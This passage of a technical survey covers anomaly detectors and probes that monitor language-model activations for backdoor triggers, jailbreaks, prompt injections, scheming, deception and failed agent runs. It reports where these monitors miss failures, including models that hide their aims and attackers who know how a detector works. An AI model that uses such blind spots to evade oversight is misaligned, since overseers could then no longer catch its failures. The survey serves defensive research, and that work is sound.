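The *local outlier factor* compares how densely the reference cases surround a new case with how densely they surround its neighbours, so it needs no covariance. *Attribution* estimates, for each attention head (a component within a layer), how much replacing the head's output with its average would change the answer. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

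The full covariance brought no clear advantage. The local outlier factor did slightly better on both models, and on Llama a simple count of new directions did about as well. Datasets and layers that were easy for one activation-based detector were also easy for the others. Results for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for the count. Estimation error may partly explain why the full covariance did not help more. The reference sets were small compared with the 4,096 features, and for another method Johnston and colleagues had to discard the directions that the trusted data did not cover.

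Combining layers made a larger difference on some tasks. For Llama on modular addition, combining the scores of all layers raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC from 0.867 for the average single layer to 0.964. For Mistral on a geography task, it raised the local outlier factor's AUROC from 0.732 to 0.846. These results mildly support scoring the whole array, but they do not show that correlations between layers matter.

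The detectors failed on much of the data outside arithmetic. On Llama, the average score over all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for the five arithmetic datasets and between 0.42 and 0.53 for five others. In three of the non-arithmetic datasets, the model had not learned to treat the test questions differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so in the other two, on city populations and review sentiment, but the detectors were still close to chance.

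Another problem arose on a science dataset where the correct answer was "true" more than 99% of the time in the reference set but "false" more than 99% of the time in the test set. Acceptable test cases were therefore unusual too. The average AUROC on Mistral's activations was 0.52, even though the activations for Alice and Bob were easy to separate with labels.

The scores also did not track wrong answers. Bob's faulty rule often gives the right answer by luck. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.79 on questions where they disagree. The detector evidently responds to the context or the kind of reasoning rather than to the error. This is the goal of mechanistic anomaly detection, but it means many flagged answers will be correct.

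### Scoring features first and layers second

The closest published detector to a separable model is Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, by Min and colleagues. It reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and works as follows:

1. For each layer, compute the change in the residual stream and standardise every feature of that change, using its mean and standard deviation over 200 clean inputs.
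2. Take the length of the standardised vector as the layer's score.
3. Standardise the layer scores and estimate their covariance across layers with shrinkage.
4. Flag the input if the Mahalanobis distance of its layer scores exceeds the 90th percentile of leave-one-out distances for the clean inputs.

Like a separable model, this method uses separate, manageable sets of parameters for features and layers. For Llama, it estimates 131,072 variances and a 32 × 32 covariance matrix, compared with 8.39 million parameters for a separable covariance. It also lets the pattern of feature variances differ between layers, which a separable covariance cannot do, but it ignores correlations between features.

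The fingerprinting method also compares only the sizes of the changes at different layers and ignores their directions. Suppose that each feature's changes at two successive layers have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. In one input, every feature deviates by one standard deviation in the same direction at both layers. In another, every deviation changes sign at the second layer. Under a separable model, the squared distance per feature is 1.1 for the first input and 10 for the second, compared with an average of 2 for acceptable inputs. The fingerprinting method cannot distinguish the two inputs because it computes identical layer scores for them. Real updates are correlated across layers, though not necessarily feature by feature, and nobody appears to have tested whether failures disrupt these correlations.

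Min and colleagues tested the method on 56 backdoored models, made by combining four base models, two kinds of bad behaviour and seven kinds of trigger. On average, the detector missed 0.7% of triggered inputs for Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% for Llama-3-8B. The Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B averages each leave out one model that behaved as if triggered even on clean inputs. Including those models raises the averages to 6.8% and 9.4%. The detector missed about 77% of triggered inputs in the two omitted models because their clean examples contained the bad behaviour, which it learned as normal.

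Min and colleagues say their false positive rate exceeded the 10% target because the calibration set was small. Part of the excess may come from the bias of fitted scores described earlier. Their leave-one-out step refits only the covariance across layers, so the feature means and standard deviations still include the held-out example. For Gaussian features and 200 examples, this makes the squared layer scores of new inputs about 2% higher than those of the calibration inputs. The shift is small, but it affects every layer in the same direction.

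The method also responded to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model has to process). Jailbreaks stood out most in the early layers, injections in the middle layers, and backdoors mostly in the later half. The most informative layer for individual backdoors ranged from 3 to 45. An overseer who does not know the threat in advance therefore has reason to monitor every layer, but combining layers can weaken a strong signal from one of them. For one backdoor in Qwen2.5-14B, a single layer had an AUROC of 0.989, yet the combined score missed 10% of triggered inputs.

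What counted as unusual depended on the setting. The detector flagged every injection of malicious code into an email task, where code is out of place. When the task was already about code, it flagged only 43% of injections on Llama-3-8B but all of them on Qwen2.5-14B. A general reference set did not work for either task, so the detector needed calibration examples from the same domain. An attacker who knows how such a detector works may be able to evade it.

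### One layer and plenty of data

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* largely rules out a shortage of reference cases, which could explain most of the difficulties so far. Its Mahalanobis baseline uses about 165,000 safe examples, with activations taken from a single layer at the last token of the response. With 4,096 features, the earlier formula for Gaussian data implies that new acceptable cases would score only about 2.5% too high.

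The safe examples included general questions, mathematics and programming, together with the harmless parts of three safety datasets. The unsafe examples came from the same three datasets and consisted of harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks. The table gives averages over five models with at least 8 billion parameters:

| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe cases caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
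| Mahalanobis distance, full covariance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Mixture of Gaussians without correlations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Distance to the nearest cluster, in selected sparse directions | 0.904 | 47% |
| Reconstruction error within the nearest cluster | 0.909 | 62% |
| Linear classifier trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.89, but at a 5% false positive rate it missed about half of the unsafe cases. Estimating the same covariance better would hardly change this, so the main advantage of a Kronecker model, that it needs less data, would not help here. It could improve on the result only if other layers or tokens contain information missing from the one vector this detector uses.

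The mixture caught more unsafe cases on average than a single Gaussian with a full covariance, even though its components model no correlations. This suggests another limitation of the single Gaussian and fits the evidence that activations form clusters, which one mean and one covariance cannot describe.

The two cluster-based methods in the table start from a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 directions. They group the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters, depending on the model, and compare each new case with its nearest cluster. In a typical Llama cluster, 22 combinations of the most frequently active directions account for 90% of the variance in those directions. This makes the large variances easy to estimate but gives little information about the small ones.

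### Failures that a safety classifier has not seen

A classifier trained on unsafe examples did best in that comparison, but the test contained the same kinds of harm as its training data. The benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), by Feng and colleagues, measures how well detectors handle kinds that were absent from training. They trained their own safety classifiers, called *guard models*, on conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested the guard models on those seven.

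The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of a conversation. The researchers add its score, multiplied by a weight, to the guard model's own score. To choose the weight without looking at the new failures, they take the largest value that does not reduce recall, the share of failures caught, on familiar unsafe conversations. They also tested *perplexity*, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations assigns low probability to the text. For guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, recall at a 1% false positive rate was:

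| New kind of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Pretending that a failed or missing tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool use from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
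| Manipulating the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Average with familiar unsafe conversations as an eighth set | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The Mahalanobis distance gave a modest gain on all six base models, which varied in size, raising average recall on the seven new kinds by 3.0 to 8.6 percentage points. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors caught slightly more than a 32-billion-parameter one with neither.

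The averages include near-total failures on insecure code and on both kinds of deception about tools. In these categories, the combination of all three scores did little better than a detector that assigned random scores, which would catch 1% of cases, and sometimes did worse. Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity averages over all tokens, so a few surprising words in a long tool transcript have little effect. The 51% for scheming comes from examples in which the assistant states its hidden aim in its visible reasoning. A model that concealed its aim might be much harder to catch.

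Recall depended on which model supplied the activations. With activations from the original pretrained model instead of the guard model, average recall on the seven new kinds was 32.1%, barely above the guard model alone. The researchers suggest that safety training makes the last token a better summary of what separates safe from unsafe text. The same training can also erase differences that were irrelevant to the training examples, and a more elaborate covariance cannot recover them. This may be why many new failures do not stand out as anomalies.

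An earlier benchmark by the same researchers, *Benchmarking anomaly detection for large language model alignment* (2025), also applied anomaly detection to misaligned behaviour. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* describes it as a first step in connecting the two fields, but without new detection methods.

### Unusual but harmless

The insecure code in MOOD is unsafe without looking unusual. To test inputs that are unusual but safe, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% with perplexity added, and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added. So a high anomaly score is poor evidence of danger unless the overseer has reason to think that harmless but unusual inputs are rare.

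Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced the false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%. Average recall over all eight unsafe sets, including the familiar one, stayed at 44.8%. The masking effect described earlier may explain why so few conversations were enough. If 20 of about 40,000 reference cases lie at the same distant point, the squared distance in that direction cannot exceed about 2,000, however far away the point is. Typical squared distances in this experiment were between 2,500 and 10,000, so the shared effect of the language would no longer stand out. Twenty failures of the same kind in the reference set could also hide later ones.

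Suppose an overseer monitors 100,000 conversations, including 100 failures spread evenly over the seven new kinds and 1,000 harmless conversations in Swahili. By a rough calculation, the guard model alone would catch 31 failures and raise 989 false alarms. Adding the Mahalanobis detector would catch seven more failures and raise 984 more false alarms, or 76 more if the reference set included the 20 Swahili examples. Even with those examples, only about one alarm in 29 from the two combined would be a real failure. The detector is therefore better suited to selecting conversations for review than to blocking them automatically.

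Ordinary English can cause the same problem, though Swahili is an extreme example. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* tested its nearest-cluster detector on everyday requests for help and on a sentence-completion dataset, neither of which was in the reference set. With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe cases, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones, depending on the model. On three of the six models, the AUROC fell below 0.5 when the new cases were included among the safe ones, meaning that safe cases tended to score higher than unsafe ones.

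However, the harmless and unsafe cases were unusual in different ways. On every model, half of the unsafe cases fell in a few clusters, and half of the new harmless cases fell in a few others. A single distance discards this information, but an overseer with some labelled examples of both kinds can use it to adjust the scores for each cluster.

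## Detecting failed agent runs from successful ones

An agent can abandon a task without raising an error or writing anything that looks harmful. Naagarajan and Streif built SILENT-Bench, a corpus of such runs, and tested whether a detector that learns only from successful runs can identify the failures. Their detector estimates each feature's variance but no correlations between features, so it is the baseline that a structured covariance model would have to outperform.

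### SILENT-Bench

The main agent in SILENT-Bench is Llama-3.1-8B, which serves customers of an airline or a shop. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent calls tools that read and change a database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state, regardless of what the agent told the customer. In a typical failure, the agent looks up the customer's details, then politely transfers the customer to a human without changing the reservation.

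The main corpus has four runs of each of 165 tasks, with 64 successes and 596 failures. The detector works as follows:

1. Record the final-layer activations at every step of the successful runs, and compute each feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ over all these steps.
2. Score each step of a new run by z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d, where h is the step's activation vector and d is 4,096. An ordinary step scores about 1.
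3. Give the run its highest step score.

To score a successful run, the researchers first leave it out of the reference. The AUROCs were:

| Score | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated tool calls and text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embedding, distance from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
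| Language model asked whether the run failed | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The 95% confidence interval for the activations is 0.708 to 0.857. Looking for repetition works less well because an agent that stops early has little to repeat. The language-model judge labeled 99% of the runs as failures, since the transcript alone often doesn't show whether a handover succeeded.

How well the text embedding detects failed runs also depends on which model plays the customer. In a smaller experiment, replacing GPT-4o with an open model in that role lowered the embedding's AUROC from 0.805 to 0.547, while the AUROC for activations went from 0.781 to 0.810.

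Failures that produce no tool error are harder to detect. On a separate pool of 73 such failures and 62 successes, the activations scored 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720. Results were mixed for confident wrong answers to maths word problems. The activations scored 0.809 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.733 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.631 for Mistral-24B, slightly below the score from its text embedding.

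The highest-scoring step is a poor indicator of where a run went wrong. In a set of 110 retail failures, it matched the labelled step 12% of the time, while always choosing the last step was right 96% of the time. Choosing the last step does well because omissions are, by convention, labelled at the point where the agent gives up. Only 66 of the 596 failures in the main corpus had a step after which the agent could no longer reach the goal.

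### Length, domain and task difficulty

Failed runs are often longer than successful ones, so a detector can do well just by measuring length. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that failed runs were 14% to 112% longer for all 19 coding agents studied. Among different agents attempting the same task, however, successful runs were about 10% longer than failed ones. Hard tasks produce long runs whatever the outcome, so length partly measures task difficulty.

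A detector that scores each run by its highest step score will flag long runs more often than short ones, even if every step is normal. If 2% of normal steps exceed the threshold, independently of each other, a five-step run will be flagged about 10% of the time and a thirty-step run about 45% of the time.

Naagarajan and Streif controlled for transcript length by regressing the run scores on its logarithm and keeping only the residuals. The AUROC of the activations fell from 0.787 to 0.679. This correction may remove too little, because transcript length is not the same as the number of steps, and it may also remove some of the real signal, because stopping early is often how a run fails.

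The mix of domains is another confound. Airline tasks account for 46 of the 64 successes, and retail tasks for 442 of the 596 failures. Labeling every retail run a failure would give an AUROC of 0.73 on the whole corpus. The activations do about as well within each domain, so the mix does not explain their result. But on airline tasks they predict failure barely better than the number of steps does, and the retail figure is based on only 18 successes.

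Task difficulty is harder to rule out. Suppose an agent fails nine of ten runs on one task and one of ten on another. Scoring each run by its task's failure rate yields an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, even though all runs of the same task get the same score. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) therefore compares failures only with successes of the same model on the same task. This *within-task AUROC* is 0.5 in the example. On 80,036 runs of coding agents, task failure rates alone gave an ordinary AUROC of 0.945.

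Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of two open coding agents during the first ten turns. The activations encoded trajectory length almost perfectly, with an R² of up to 0.98, but the probes' within-task AUROC for predicting failure averaged only 0.51. They found failures easier to predict late in a run and in weaker models, so SILENT-Bench, which has a weak agent and a detector that uses the finished run, is probably an easier case.

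The SILENT-Bench result may still partly reflect familiar tasks. The run being scored is left out of the reference, but other successful runs of the same task remain and could make a success look normal. The corpus has four runs per task, so runs of the same task can be compared with each other, though on at most 64 tasks.

### Reference size, contamination and a changed agent

Several further experiments used a smaller corpus of 165 runs with 21 successes. Their AUROCs are somewhat optimistic because the reference includes the successes being scored. For the activations, the AUROC falls from 0.842 to 0.781 when each success is left out of the reference while it is scored, so this bias matters even for a detector that estimates only means and variances.

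The AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 as the reference set shrank from 21 runs to 5, and it was 0.803 with 3 runs. Failed runs in this corpus average about five steps. If successful runs are about as long, five of them supply about 25 readings per feature, and each estimated variance is typically off by about 30%. These errors largely average out over 4,096 features, but a full covariance estimate would be more sensitive to having so few readings.

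Adding nine failed runs to the 21 successful ones (30% contamination) left the AUROC at 0.849, while the text embedding's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.753. Naagarajan and Streif explain that most steps of a failed run are normal, so adding failed runs hardly changes the reference.

Ignoring correlations may also protect the detector when some reference vectors come from failed runs. Suppose a failure shifts each of 4,096 independent features by 0.3 standard deviations. With no failures in the reference set, this shift adds 369 to the squared distance, whether or not the detector models correlations. If 30% of the reference vectors have the same shift, a new failure still adds 177 under separate variances, because each feature's variance rises by only 2%. Under a full covariance, the masking described earlier reduces the increase to 2.3, even with unlimited data.

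The best way to combine step scores depends on the task. Using the highest step score was best or tied on only 3 of 13 datasets. On the maths problems with Qwen2.5-32B, averaging the three highest step scores raised the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.853. On customer-service runs with an open model as the customer, the highest step score gave an AUROC of 0.810, while the average over all steps gave 0.651. A single Mahalanobis distance for the whole run could dilute an anomaly in the same way as averaging over all steps.

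To simulate a changed agent, the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. On airline tasks, the AUROC was 0.818 for the original agent, 0.793 for the changed agent with the old reference, and 0.814 for the changed agent with a new reference. Raising the temperature is a milder change than switching to a new model or a new set of tools. AUROC doesn't measure whether the old alarm threshold still gives the intended false positive rate.

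The last experiment trained a classifier on labelled successes and failures, using each run's average activations. Its AUROC was 0.793, compared with 0.842 for the detector that used no failures. The classifier was scored on runs it had not seen, so the fairer comparison is with the detector's score of 0.781, which makes the two methods about equal. The data contained 21 successes and 144 failures, whereas an overseer usually has fewer failures than successes, so the result is weak evidence of how much a few labelled failures would help. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports much better results for supervised probes, which saved up to 60% of tokens by stopping failing runs early. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that early predictions from activations can reflect task difficulty.

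### Sequence models and synthetic failures

The SILENT-Bench detector's score for a run does not depend on the order of the recorded steps. Two other detectors use the order, but their designers relied on synthetic failures. For *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a recurrent network on text embeddings of the steps in an agent's plan. The network learns to reconstruct good plans and to match each plan to its task, so a poor reconstruction or a poor match signals an anomaly. Advani made test anomalies by having GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into good plans, such as searching for new apps in the middle of a telephone-contract request.

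In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took expert runs from five domains, including coding and web navigation, altered one step, and had a language model continue the run from there. The altered runs contain reasoning or tool errors, redundant steps, or an agent that continues when it should stop. The researchers then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model to classify each run and name the first faulty step.

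| Detector | Input | Learns from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naagarajan and Streif | Activations | Successful runs | AUROC of 0.787 on natural failures |
| Advani | Text of planned steps | 5,752 good plans, with a threshold tuned on synthetic anomalies | F1 of 0.88 and 0.94 on two synthetic sets |
| Liu and colleagues | Text of thoughts, actions and observations | About 57,000 runs, half of them with synthetic anomalies | Macro-F1 of 0.82, and the exact faulty step in 54% of cases |

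F1 combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are real anomalies), and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the normal and anomalous classes. Without fine-tuning, TrajAD's base model had a macro-F1 of 0.70 and located only 6% of the faults. TrajAD could still detect anomalies in a domain left out of training, with a macro-F1 of 0.83, but the share of faults it located fell from 53% to 38%.

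These scores may partly reflect how the designers made the anomalies. Inserting steps makes a plan longer, so a detector could do well by counting steps, and Advani's baselines do not include a step count. In TrajAD, a language model wrote the end of every anomalous run but not of the normal ones, so the classifier could have learned to recognise that model's style. The same style would be present in the held-out domain, so testing there would not rule this out.

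Advani also tested the detector on 3,986 failures from two outside benchmarks, and its recall was 0.86 on one and 0.92 on the other. But these sets contain no normal runs, so the false positive rate on them is unknown, and a detector could reach a recall of 1 just by flagging every plan in an unfamiliar format.

Neither synthetic set represents an agent that stops too early, the most common failure in SILENT-Bench. TrajAD's categories include continuing for too long but not stopping too early. Injection also cannot produce fabricated claims in a live run, according to *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which therefore took its examples of them from natural failures. For data pipelines, *DataTrace* (2026) compared 258 tests on injected faults with ten real incidents and found no overlap between the types of fault. Most of the real faults produced no visible symptom.

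### Would a structured covariance help?

The best argument for modelling correlations is Naagarajan and Streif's finding, in SILENT-Bench, that most of the separation between failures and successes lay outside the main directions in which successful runs vary. A Mahalanobis distance would give more weight to directions with less variation. Correlations between steps could also help. For example, handing over to a human is a normal last step, and may be suspicious only because of what the agent did or failed to do before it.

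Some evidence suggests that modeling the dependence between steps is useful. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) learns how activations evolve over successful runs and uses departures from this pattern to locate failing steps. *ReCast* (2026) implements this method after reducing 5,120 features to 64 principal components, which might discard the directions that mattered most in SILENT-Bench. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a recurrent monitor caught 51% of the failures that had at least nine steps after they began, while a Mahalanobis distance caught 17%. Neither caught any of the failures that had three or fewer. The first group made up only 7% of all failures, and the second made up 61%.

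The main objection is that there is too little data. At about five steps each, 64 successful runs supply only about 320 vectors for 4,096 features. This reference set therefore doesn't cover most of the directions outside the main ones, and neither shrinkage nor a separable model can recover the variances in those directions.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) had more data in *VLA-FAIL*, a study of robot models that turn camera images and instructions into a sequence of planned movements. They fitted a full covariance to the final-layer features at each position in the sequence, using the robot's training data and no failures. On average, the resulting distance detected failures about as well as two neural-network alternatives applied to the same features.

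Using one mean and one covariance for all positions worked much worse than using separate ones for each position. For one robot model, the average area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.91 to 0.74 over six tasks. The drop could come from sharing the mean, the covariance, or both. A separable model has a separate mean for each row, but it cannot represent features that covary differently at each position. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops, a failure similar to the omissions in SILENT-Bench.

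*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) also tested the Mahalanobis distance on a robot. The method had the highest detection accuracy for unfamiliar failures but tended to overfit the calibration set. Shrinkage and dimension reduction made it more stable but obscured the differences it was meant to detect.

### An experiment that would decide it

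Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used a useful corpus of ten runs of each of 500 coding tasks from two open models, with the exact tokens saved so that others can recompute the activations. One model had both successes and failures on 203 tasks, and the other had both on 174. The general comparison proposed earlier would need four changes for these runs.

The designer should divide the data by task, so that no task appears in both the reference and the test set. Rotating the tasks through five test sets would let every task with both outcomes contribute to the result. Fitting groups of 256 features separately, as suggested earlier, would keep the low-variance directions. With these groups and windows of five steps, a unique separable fit needs 53 successful runs, and 500 runs would give about ten rows per feature.

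Second, the models should differ by one ingredient at a time:

1. One mean and one variance per feature, as in SILENT-Bench.
2. A separate mean for each step.
3. Correlations between features, with the same feature covariance at every step.
4. Correlations between steps, in either a separable or a Kronecker-sum model.

Third, all models should combine the steps the same way. Predicting each step from the earlier ones in the window splits the squared distance into one score per step, so the designer can compare both the highest score and the total. The window should end at the same turn in every run to remove differences in length. A second test on the last five steps would be for detecting premature endings, though an overseer could use it only after the run finishes.

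Fourth, the measure should be within-task AUROC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 142 tasks with both successful and failed runs, which gave a standard error of 0.019, small enough to detect an AUROC about 0.05 above chance.

If the third model outperforms the second on both agents, correlations between features are worth estimating. If the fourth outperforms the third, correlations between steps are worth estimating too. The designer could also shuffle the steps within each run and refit the fourth model. Any gain that remains after shuffling does not come from the order of the steps.

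## What a handful of known failures adds

The detectors described so far learn from acceptable cases, which do not show the directions in which failures differ. The squared Mahalanobis distance therefore adds up deviations in every direction. Even a few known failures suggest which direction to watch.

### The cost of watching every direction

Suppose an activation vector has p = 4,096 Gaussian features, and the designer knows the true mean μ and covariance Σ. Every failure adds the same shift δ to an otherwise ordinary vector. The shift has Mahalanobis length Δ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = 4, so failures lie on average four standard deviations from μ along the direction that best separates them from ordinary vectors.

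For an acceptable case, the squared distance has mean p and variance 2p. For a failure, it has mean p + Δ² and variance 2p + 4Δ². The difference between a random failure's score and a random acceptable case's score therefore has mean 16 and variance 4p + 4Δ² = 16,448, which is a standard deviation of 128. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

Φ(16/128) ≈ 0.55,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

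A designer who knows δ can use the score δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) instead. Its mean is 0 for acceptable cases and 16 for failures, and its variance is 16 for both. The difference between a failure's score and an acceptable case's score has mean 16 and standard deviation √32 ≈ 5.7, so the AUROC is Φ(2.83) ≈ 0.998. At a false positive rate of 1%, this score detects 95% of failures, while the squared distance detects 1.6%.

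The failure raises both scores by 16 on average, but the squared distance also contains the random variation of 4,095 directions that the failure does not affect. The shift would have to be 19.5 standard deviations long for the squared distance to reach an AUROC of 0.998. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, state more generally that, as p grows, a test based on the squared distance becomes powerless if Δ²/√p tends to zero. In this example, the ratio is 0.25.

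The test is still a sensible default because, among all tests, it has the highest guaranteed power against shifts of a given length in an unknown direction. Partial knowledge of the direction helps. For example, if the features are uncorrelated and the shift affects only one of them, flagging the largest single deviation gives an AUROC of about 0.76, even if the designer does not know which feature shifts.

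### A linear discriminant from a few failures

With k known failures, the designer can estimate the shift by subtracting the reference mean from the failures' average f̄. Putting this estimate in place of δ gives the *linear discriminant*

score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f̄ − μ).

The discriminant uses the same precision matrix as the Mahalanobis distance, so a designer who has fitted a covariance for anomaly detection needs only one more vector, the mean f̄ of the known failures. If f̄ is exact and failures have the same covariance as acceptable cases, no other score separates the two groups better.

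With few failures, f̄ is far from exact. Its error has covariance Σ/k, which adds p/k to the average squared length of the estimated shift. With ten failures, that length is 16 + 409.6 = 425.6, and 96% of it is noise. Measured in standard deviations of the score, the gap between failures and acceptable cases is about

Δ² / √(Δ² + p/k),

and the AUROC is Φ of this gap divided by √2. The following values are illustrations for Δ = 4 and a known covariance, not measurements on a real model:

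| Score | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC | Failures caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, no failures needed | – | 0.55 | 1.6% |
| Discriminant from 1 failure | 0.25 | 0.57 | 2% |
| Discriminant from 10 failures | 0.78 | 0.71 | 6% |
| Discriminant from 100 failures | 2.12 | 0.93 | 42% |
| Discriminant from 1,000 failures | 3.57 | 0.99 | 89% |
| Discriminant with the true shift | 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

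A detector that uses one known failure does slightly better than the squared distance. Using ten known failures improves the ranking considerably, but the detector still misses 94% of failures at a strict threshold.

### When the covariance is also an estimate

*On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (Wang and Jiang, 2017) derives the effect of estimating the means and the covariance. Error in the reference mean adds p/n under the square root, where n is the number of reference cases. Using an unrestricted sample covariance then multiplies the whole gap by about √(1 − p/n). With 8,192 reference vectors, twice the number of features, the AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.65 for ten failures and from 0.93 to 0.85 for a hundred.

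Applying the discriminant to a whole Llama array is harder because the noise term p/k grows with the number of entries. With 131,072 entries and the same Δ, the AUROC would be 0.54 with ten failures and 0.62 with a hundred, even if the covariance were known. Using all the layers would help only if it made the shift much larger.

A Kronecker model reduces the error in the covariance but not the error in f̄. To reduce that error, the designer also has to assume some structure in the shift. In radar, Greenewald and colleagues know the form of a moving vehicle's echo, which is a pattern across antennas multiplied by a pattern across pulses. The best filter for a known echo is Σ⁻¹ times that echo, the same formula as the discriminant. They note that with an unstructured sample covariance, this filter needs at least twice as many training samples as dimensions.

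The same idea could work for activations if a failure shifted the features in the same pattern at every layer, with a strength that varied across layers in a known way. The designer could then combine the 32 rows into one vector of 4,096 features without losing any of the shift's length. With a known covariance, this brings the AUROC back to 0.71 for ten failures and 0.93 for a hundred. Estimating the feature factor of a separable covariance from 200 reference arrays instead gives about 0.63 and 0.78. These figures depend on the separable model being correct and the layer factor being known.

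Brain recordings provide evidence that covariance structure can help a linear discriminant. Sosulski and Tangermann (2022), in *Introducing Block-Toeplitz Covariance Matrices to Remaster Linear Discriminant Analysis*, classified short windows of brain activity from 213 people. Assuming that each channel was stationary within a window raised the AUROC by up to 0.06 compared with ordinary shrinkage. Performance hardly changed when they increased the number of time points twentyfold. Stationarity is a reasonable assumption for short brain recordings but, as discussed earlier, a poor one for a model's layers.

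### Failures that do not share a direction

The table above assumes that all failures have the same shift. If there are instead five equally common kinds, each with a shift of length 4 in a direction unrelated to the others, their average shift is shorter, and the AUROC falls to 0.54 with ten failures and 0.63 with a hundred. Even unlimited examples would raise it only to 0.90. The discriminant would on average do no better than chance on a sixth kind whose direction is unrelated to those five.

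Training a separate discriminant for each kind of failure avoids averaging the kinds together. With twenty failures of one kind, the AUROC on that kind is 0.78. But running five discriminants creates five chances for a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold.

Experiments on deception suggest that real failures vary in this way. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 9B by instructing it to behave honestly or dishonestly while stating simple facts, and tested them on ten datasets of deceptive responses. A probe trained with a standard pair of instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best general-purpose probe reached 0.721. Choosing the best of 23 more specific probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

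The 0.797 is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the probes after seeing the test results. The differences between datasets are still large. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than the lies. A probe designed for that kind of pressure scored 0.697. Probes trained on examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, which shows that the activations contained the information, but the general probes lacked the right direction to detect it.

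### Probes trained on one to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well probes learn from a few positive examples and many negative ones. One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 negatives. The other, with 340 negatives, was to detect dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, which had answered correctly when asked neutrally and then falsely under pressure.

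They compared training on all the negatives with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best probes:

| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
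| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

The gains with few positives are close to what the Gaussian illustration implies. With ten failures and only ten acceptable cases, the error in the reference mean is as large as the error in f̄, and the AUROC is 0.65 instead of 0.71. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the real tasks have different shifts and the probes did not use a known covariance.

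Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o mini to write additional spam emails based on the real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives with these emails raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Ten or twenty times as many positives gave worse results, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Larger models generally needed fewer positives.

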